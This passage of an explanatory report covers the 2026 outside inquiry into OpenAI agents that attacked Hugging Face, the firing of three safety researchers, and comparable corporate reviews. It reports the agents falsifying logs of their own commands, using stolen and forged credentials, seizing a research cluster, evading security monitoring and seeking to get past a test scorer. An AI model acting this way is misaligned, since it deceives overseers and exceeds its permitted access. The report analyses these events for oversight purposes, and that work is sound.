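| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first; later some 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full message board | A much fuller draft, with a warning that most of the relevant activity was missing |
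| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete record for the agreed dates |

The 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. Once the investigators had pieced them together, they had more than 70,000 messages and files.

The extra visits changed the findings a great deal. Until the third one, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On that visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. The public would have learned none of this if the inquiry had ended as planned on 31 July.

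OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, although it did not at first give them everything they wanted. On 3 August they had proposed collecting a broader set of data, but said they could continue without it as long as they described what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue without it because, it said, collecting the full data would take much longer. It changed its mind after its own test showed how much data the investigators lacked. OpenAI had already announced that METR and Redwood would publish their terms and findings, so a report that complained of missing evidence would have been embarrassing. That probably gave the investigators some leverage. But on the later visits they received only more records on the same seven questions and dates.

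OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed no more than thirty in the published report, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They marked redactions in the text where they could agree with OpenAI on how to describe them. At the front of the report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

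The investigators' statement that any passages OpenAI cut were unimportant protects against the removal of a major finding. OpenAI could cut a passage, but it could not make the investigators call it unimportant, and readers would have noticed if the statement was missing or hedged. The statement is less help against milder changes, because Wijk and colleagues also revised their emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot compare the drafts.

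### Reading the logs with AI

The investigators had far more material than they could read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens each (tokens are the words or parts of words that models process), and a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years to finish.

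The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They had it search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and rate the examples it found. They used more copies of the model to follow up the results, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand. Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", The Indian Express reported.

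The model made obvious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing, which Wijk called "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding label, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

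Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

Some of their findings are therefore more reliable than others. The figure of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board is consistent with the 1,196 transcripts found by a simple text search, which required no judgment from a model. The investigators also tested how complete their data was by asking the model to find the author of each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack is less reliable because it depends on the model's classification of what each agent was doing.

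The findings about deception are the least certain. The investigators found only a few attempts to mislead people, mostly bland descriptions of malicious files, and warned that their searches could have missed much clearer cases. On the last visit, they did not have time to read most of the model's findings on agents evading security monitoring.

They argued that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had. That is true, but OpenAI was partly responsible for how little time they had. A longer inquiry would still have needed AI to read the logs, but people would have had far more time to check the results.

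### What the terms left out

The outside investigation's largest omission was an attack on OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI, agents forged administrator credentials for the package service on 13 July and, over the following six days, gained full control of a research cluster, a group of computers that supported the virtual machines used in its research. The Indian Express reported that the agents' activity also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data on the public internet. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said that the investigation had covered only a small part of events, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. Redwood was one of the two organisations that took part in the investigation, so his criticism is unlikely to come from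 hostility to the project.

Leaving out those six days also weakened the findings on the days that were in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the ability to edit or delete its messages. Wijk and colleagues thought agents had probably not changed much, because the ones they saw trying to delete messages had failed. But they had no transcripts from the later attack, so they could not check this.

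The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that is OpenAI's. OpenAI found that one training run behind the main model had increasingly rewarded it for probing its test environment for hidden files and weaknesses. It also believes that models learned to exchange unauthorised messages because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and neither makes the company look good, but the investigators could not test them against the training data. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

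For employees who had warned about weak monitoring, the most important omission is the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could not assess the decisions to let a test continue after the June alert and to resume testing in July, although both fell within the agreed dates. OpenAI assessed its own response instead, and its accounts were slightly inconsistent. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it wrote "should have". It also announced a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR and Redwood had also agreed not to examine whether such rules would work.

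OpenAI's report covered the whole period from May to July, which the outside one did not. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report had no code, was noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's account, and omitted the exact instructions that researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues gave some of those instructions. They reported that the agents were clearly told to use only one specified weakness in each program, and warned that they would fail if they got the answer any other way.

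### Was the investigation independent?

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praised OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but objected that a company with a great deal to lose had chosen who would investigate and what they would see. Three people had six days to examine an incident that had begun in May. The company would also decide how to respond to the findings, and could do the same after the next incident.

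Another problem is that invited investigators want to be invited again, and a company that feels badly treated can invite someone else next time, or nobody. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that while investigating they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

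The researchers were honest to admit this, and their admission should make readers more cautious about the report's tone than about its facts. Researchers in this position are unlikely to invent evidence or hide a major discovery, particularly when their reputation depends on being believed. They are more likely to describe a restriction politely or leave out a criticism that they could defend but don't need. The report's warm thanks to OpenAI may be sincere, but they are poor evidence of how well the company behaved.

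METR and OpenAI both answered that the inquiry set a precedent. No law required OpenAI to admit outsiders, but it let them in while its own investigation was still going on. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning and which it said were unredacted. It also removed some of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol that had interfered with the analysis, and raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

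The best argument in OpenAI's favour is that the outsiders corrected its first account. On 21 July the company said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But they lacked a way past the scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got those answers. By 26 August OpenAI was also reporting that most of the agents already had the correct answers. It might have discovered this itself, but it has said that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

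The critics and defenders are largely addressing different questions. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions, and they published enough about their methods and doubts for others to judge those conclusions. But OpenAI controlled the agenda, and its choices kept attention on the agents' strange behaviour and away from the decisions of the people in charge of them. OpenAI may not have intended this, since it was also worried about its intellectual property and wanted a report quickly.

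The report also had consequences that OpenAI cannot have wanted. Jacob Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that it had shocked him, and he resigned from Anthropic days later. In his case an outside investigation led to worker pressure, whereas people who ask what employees can achieve usually have in mind worker pressure leading to an investigation.

### METR's own proposal and air-accident inquiries

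METR's proposal of 28 July is a fair standard for the inquiry, since METR wrote it before seeing any of the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wanted them to have complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also test whether a model trained without parts of that data still misbehaved.

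At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually got close to complete transcripts for the agreed dates. They could not run the main model or search the training data, so they could not say whether the hack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or what in their training had produced the behaviour. METR had listed all of these questions in its proposal, but had also accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By that standard, the inquiry was a good first stage, but the difficult stage remained to be done.

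Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She told The New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express reprinted, that if outsiders could get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, they could get access to AI systems.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It does not need an invitation from the airline or the manufacturer, and it can subpoena records and witnesses. Its investigators see trade secrets, but the law restricts what the agency may publish about them. This addresses Glaese's concern differently from OpenAI's approach, which protected the company's secrets largely by limiting what investigators could see.

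Air-accident investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. The NTSB includes an aircraft's manufacturer in its inquiry because the engineers who built the aircraft understand it best. METR's reliance on OpenAI's researchers was therefore not a defect in itself, but the two cases differ in who has the final say. An aircraft maker can check facts and propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and the company cannot remove passages from it. The NTSB can also restrict a company's access for breaking the rules, as it did in 2024 after Boeing discussed an investigation with journalists.

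Air accident investigators also have more precisely timed evidence, because airliners have to carry recorders that log the flight second by second. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct when each action took place, using moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In tests, their estimates were usually within a minute, but the worst was about nine hours out. AI companies could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping precise logs, which would help their own investigators as much as anyone else's.

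The comparison has limits. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model under investigation several times. Its investigators can also rely on decades of agreement about what makes an aircraft safe, while AI researchers have no similar agreement about AI. But air-accident agencies usually publish preliminary facts within about a month, similar to the four weeks METR and Redwood took. A public body could have worked as fast at the start and then investigated the questions OpenAI had excluded.

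Cotra, one of the three people in the room, argued after the report came out that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. In Congress, Subramanyam was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, and had asked to join another, the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors of the second bill wanted a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

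## Why were three researchers fired after the investigation, and what did it do to other staff?

On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR and Redwood published their report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, but the three believe it was for pressing the company on safety. OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle the dispute.

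### What the three had been asking for

Many AI models write out notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read these notes to see what a model is trying to do, as METR and Redwood did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve this source of evidence. Wang co-wrote it with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted.

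Developers could lose this evidence by building models that do more of their thinking internally and write less of it down. If such models are more capable, a company that avoids them for safety's sake may fall behind one that doesn't. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

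Balesni also wanted outside auditors to have better access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access". In a post reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements to what they could see. He said he asked colleagues why this was happening, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

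Korbak had complained that METR would not get enough access, and had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. He criticised the company openly. In a post quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Wang worried mainly that AI was being developed too fast. In July she signed an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the letter she and her two colleagues later sent to OpenAI, she had coined the term "pacing" for this idea.

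Most of this was worker pressure, and much of the argument took place inside the company.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he shared some of the underlying concern and warned of a race between companies to build models that nobody can monitor. He also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder for people to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

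In questions dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of "recurrent depth" and other changes to Astra on oversight of its agents. In a recurrent design, a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so people can read less of its work. The Information's source had therefore probably helped prompt a senator's questions about a design decision within nine days. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find that source, since its model designs are among its most closely guarded secrets.

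Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

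About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) published, Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He learned only afterwards that his two colleagues had lost their jobs too.

All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly identified the news site's source.

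Korbak described setting messages to disappear as a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and people who handle secrets do have good reason not to keep old conversations on their phones. But the setting may also have deleted the best record of what the researchers told Greenblatt. If so, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use those messages to show whether there was a leak.

### The two sides' accounts

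OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The researchers have been more specific about what the company told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said in public |
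|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI never told him which messages it objected to | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same remark about Signal, and nothing specific to him |
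| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported it when she opened a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

Some of these statements are hard to reconcile. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over communicating with METR, but Forlini reported that the company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. The two sides may partly be describing the same events differently. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the inquiry, so Korbak may have taken an objection to those chats as an objection to his work with METR, while OpenAI considered them part of a leak investigation.

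Wang's case is more puzzling. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, accused the employees of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" seems to fit Wang's use of the inbox, but a spokeswoman later said that was not the problem. Perhaps OpenAI objected to something Wang did with an email, but it has not said so. Wang says she did not share the contents with anyone.

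The researchers think that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. The timing fits, since the firings followed months of criticism and an embarrassing outside report. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff who argue hardest for outside oversight also tend to talk most to outsiders, so a search for a leak would reach them early whether or not it was honest.

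It would be more useful to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. The security team questioned other employees too, and if Korbak is right, many people in the industry use disappearing messages. If others at OpenAI had used Signal with outside researchers in the same way and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence that the company's stated reason was a pretext. If the company had fired everyone it caught doing so, its explanation would be much more credible.

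OpenAI's past gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI's bluntness with Aschenbrenner about his security memo made the company look worse and may have affected how it handled the 2026 firings. This is speculation, and he accepts that an employer can have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep a dismissal private.

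The public has statements from both sides, the researchers' letter and part of an internal memo. It does not have the findings of OpenAI's investigation, the rules the company applied, or a record of the permission Balesni says he received. The researchers say they never got a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. Privacy is a reason not to publish such a document, but it does not explain why OpenAI would withhold it from them.

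### Who decides what was allowed

Korbak's job carried a risk, whoever is right about the firings. Answering outside investigators' questions well means giving them unpublished information, often in a quick reply to something nobody had foreseen. Korbak did this on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. If the company later objects to a message, it also decides whether the employee went too far, even though the message may have helped outsiders expose the company's own failures.

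It is particularly hard to know how much to disclose about AI models. To explain why a model's written reasoning is incomplete, a researcher may have to describe something of how the model works internally, which OpenAI wants to protect above almost anything else. Greenblatt's position made the judgment harder still, because Korbak was supposed to help him investigate, Balesni agreed with him about how companies should build their models, and OpenAI's security team suspected him of leaking.

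OpenAI does need to deal with real leaks. If every employee could decide which secrets counted as safety information, the company would have a strong reason to keep staff and outsiders away from its designs. But it can protect secrets with rules that people can read beforehand. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", it told its staff they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Anthropic's staff could still misjudge a borderline case, but they would at least know which subjects were off limits.

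A shared channel that kept every message would also have helped, because Korbak and OpenAI could have used it to show exactly what he had told Greenblatt and what the company objected to.

### The letter to the board

The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's board members and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts. If that is true, some of the letter's recipients could have confirmed it.

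Their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the firings as an excuse to back out. They also urged it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep supporting open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. In these recommendations, they did not ask for their jobs back or for an outside review of their firings.

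In a memo to staff on 7 October, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Two days later, OpenAI said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It also denied ever firing an employee for raising concerns. AI companies are unlikely to announce that they oppose open discussion, and thezvi observed that OpenAI would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it strongly supported them.

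In the letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that staff would not have to guess. This request would have been easier to check, but OpenAI did not promise to meet it in its public statement. The company said only that many of its researchers already worked productively with such organisations.

### Were other staff afraid to speak?

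When an employer punishes someone for raising a concern, or appears to, other employees may keep quiet because they fear the same treatment, which is known as a chilling effect. The three researchers wrote in their letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

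The fear would be understandable. If an employer explains a dismissal, other staff can avoid the conduct that led to it. OpenAI's staff heard that three colleagues had broken rules on sensitive information, but they could not learn from the public explanation which rules were broken or how. A cautious employee might avoid talking to outside researchers altogether, even when OpenAI would have allowed it.

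However, the evidence that this happened is weak, because it consists of what unnamed colleagues reportedly told the three researchers, who are in a dispute with the company. The researchers have not said how many colleagues they heard from, or whether any of those colleagues had called off a conversation or withheld a concern. Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Fear would explain that silence, but so would advice from lawyers or uncertainty about what the three had done.

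Some staff kept talking. In November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Any OpenAI employees who spoke to Axios without permission took a considerable risk, since the firings had happened only weeks earlier.

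Some people still talked, but the firings may have discouraged others. The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many worked at OpenAI or how many other people refused to talk. An employee who no longer feels safe speaking to METR may even turn to a journalist, because a journalist can promise to keep the conversation secret from the company. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's approach to risk under his own name at about the same time, but he was resigning.

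OpenAI could produce much better evidence by counting the safety concerns that staff raised through its Integrity Line before and after the firings, and letting an outsider check the figures. A fall would be hard to interpret by itself, since the hack had probably increased reports over the summer. A survey asking employees whether they had avoided a particular conversation, and why, would help show whether they were afraid or just had little to report.

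### The House letter and the rules that followed

On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked what information the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Answers to the letter's 11 sets of questions were due by 13 November.

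The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers defend themselves differently, saying they never shared anything confidential. If OpenAI showed that one of them had, that researcher's denial would be false, but the lawmakers could still argue that the disclosure deserved protection.

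No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December. The company may have replied privately, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) had published OpenAI's answer to his August letter, an answer he called "insufficient", and would probably have published a second one too. House Democrats were in the minority, so they could not compel a reply.

None of the three researchers had announced a legal complaint by early December, and neither OpenAI nor its board had announced an outside review of the firings. California sued OpenAI in November over about 80 incidents and blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Internal messages about the firings might become public through that case, but only if the court considers them relevant.

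OpenAI introduced new terms for conversations between its staff and outside evaluators. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send assessors to work inside the company. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but gave it a narrower assignment than METR had proposed.

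Apollo's terms affect employees most directly. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

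These terms give staff some of the clarity the three had asked for. An employee who follows them can answer any later charge of using an unsanctioned channel. But the company also learns who wants to talk before the assessors have heard what that person has to say, which will deter anyone whose complaint is about the managers in charge. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has not said whether the firings influenced the terms.

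## What happens when a company hires its own outside reviewers?

Few AI companies have outside assessors working in their offices. When a serious internal dispute arises, companies more commonly hire a law firm. Its lawyers can often see far more than METR saw at OpenAI, because the company can give them access to email accounts and personnel files without worrying about what they will publish. The public usually learns much less for the same reason.

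Under American law, attorney–client privilege keeps a company's confidential conversations with its lawyers out of court, and it usually covers an investigation that lawyers run in order to give legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so the company decides who else hears what employees tell the lawyers. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a judge can still demand the emails that the lawyers read. But a company that publishes its lawyers' report may give up the privilege over some of the material behind it, and the report can help anyone who wants to sue. A company can therefore have honest reasons to publish only a short summary, but outsiders then have to judge the investigation from the company's own account of it.

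Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have each ordered a review of something that had angered or divided their people. Microsoft then cut off part of a military customer's service, OpenAI kept its chief executive, and Google changed some of its personnel rules.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the spring of 2025, some Microsoft employees were protesting against the company's sales of AI and cloud services to the Israeli military. Several of them interrupted a speech by Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, according to Combs (2025), in *Microsoft Gaza accusations*. Neowin (2025) reported that the company later fired two protesters, and that a group called No Azure for Apartheid was behind much of the dissent. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform.)

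On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that, after employees and the public raised concerns about media reports, it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. By the company's own account, staff pressure helped to bring about a review, although the press coverage had prompted much of that pressure. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft concluded that it had no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service.

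Critics could check little of the review. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its full findings, and Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted that the post was unsigned. The company also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Given these gaps, the lack of evidence of harm was a weak reason to believe that no harm had occurred.

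According to GeekWire, The Guardian reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was using Azure to store and process millions of daily phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. CTech adds that the unit's unofficial motto for the project was "a million calls an hour". The Guardian drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and Israeli intelligence, so some insiders had helped by giving evidence to journalists, whether or not they also joined the protests.

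Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. This time it named the law firm and promised at the outset to publish the factual findings. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

The reviewers found the evidence for that decision in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and it supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explained that nobody had opened the ministry's data, because the company does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation.

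Microsoft must have had at least some of those records in May, when it announced that the ministry had kept to the company's terms. The main difference was probably that reviewers now knew what to look for. A bill for storage in the Netherlands looks ordinary unless someone has alleged that a spy agency is keeping intercepted phone calls there. Smith thanked The Guardian. Some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company couldn't get because of its privacy commitments.

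The protesters helped to obtain the first review and kept attention on the subject after that review had cleared the company. The journalists supplied an allegation specific enough to investigate. In the second review, Covington and its consultants found enough support in Microsoft's records for the company to act against a government customer without relying on anonymous sources. The protests alone had not led Microsoft to act by May. It is harder to tell whether The Guardian's reporting would have done so without the protests. Smith announced the decision in a message to staff, acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, and mentioned a recent meeting where he had discussed it with them. He was clearly thinking about their reaction, but a report of mass surveillance with data stored in Europe would have worried Microsoft's lawyers even if no employee had protested.

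In late August, while Covington was working, Microsoft fired four more employees after protests on its premises. Two of them had joined a sit-in in the office of Smith, the company's president. Microsoft seems to have taken the protesters' complaint seriously even though it objected to the occupation, but the later decision did not protect the people it had fired.

The protesters had called on Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, but the company disabled only specified services and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* acknowledges that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform, so the employees may have ended only Microsoft's part in the surveillance.

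Microsoft published that summary in 2026 as its final update. Covington had finished its work after Smith's announcement, and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had promised in August to share those findings, but it shared few details. It did not publish Covington's report, and the summary repeats Smith's brief September description of the evidence. SC Media had reported that the review confirmed mass surveillance of Palestinians, but Microsoft has publicly said only that the evidence supports elements of The Guardian's reporting, without specifying which ones. Microsoft also did not disclose in the summary whether any of its employees knew what Unit 8200 was storing.

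Even calling the second review "external" is generous. The word appears in the title, but in the text Microsoft calls the review an "attorney-directed internal investigation". Both descriptions are accurate because Covington's lawyers came from outside the company but worked for it. A company in this position can choose either one.

The summary gives more detail about Microsoft's changes. Covington suggested improvements at the company's request, and Microsoft says it is adopting them along with its own ideas. It is tightening its checks before signing national-security contracts. It has also opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where any employee can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company is developing or selling technology against its own policies. Staff can use it to raise complaints like the protesters', but the team that receives them is inside Microsoft.

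Another change concerns employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Microsoft does not explain why it made this change, but one possible problem is that an employee with such a clearance might know how a military customer uses a service and be forbidden to tell Microsoft. If that happened here, a hotline would not have revealed the information, and interviews with dozens of employees could have missed it too.

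### OpenAI and WilmerHale

At OpenAI in 2023, the complaint came from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, who had compiled memos about Sam Altman's conduct. The board dismissed Altman in November. Andrew Marantz, who investigated the episode for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the memos describe many smaller incidents, with no single damning fact, that together led Sutskever to conclude he could not trust Altman with such powerful technology. Most of the staff sided with Altman and signed a letter that helped to restore him within days.

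In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said the directors who had dismissed Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. They had bargaining power that employees who complain rarely have, because Altman's supporters needed them to go. The directors got the investigation but had no control over how it was run.

That control passed to two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Farrow says Altman had helped to install Taylor and Summers. They replied in The Economist that the old board, including the departing directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, because both sides had to agree on the new board. Either way, the people supervising the investigation owed their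 positions to the deal that brought Altman back.

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. They looked at problems that people had raised with the old board and at others they discovered themselves. They briefed Taylor and Summers's committee several times, and in March 2024 OpenAI released the committee's summary.

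According to this summary, the old board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require dismissal. The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. They had dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

But the summary does not say why they had lost it, or whether they were right to. In November 2023 the board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement accurately described its reasons, which means that the directors believed the accusation, not that it was true. Asking whether his conduct mandated removal also set a high bar, because a board can sensibly dismiss a chief executive for much less. Altman's supporters could treat the result as clearing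 him, but The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley still stood by their decision in May 2024.

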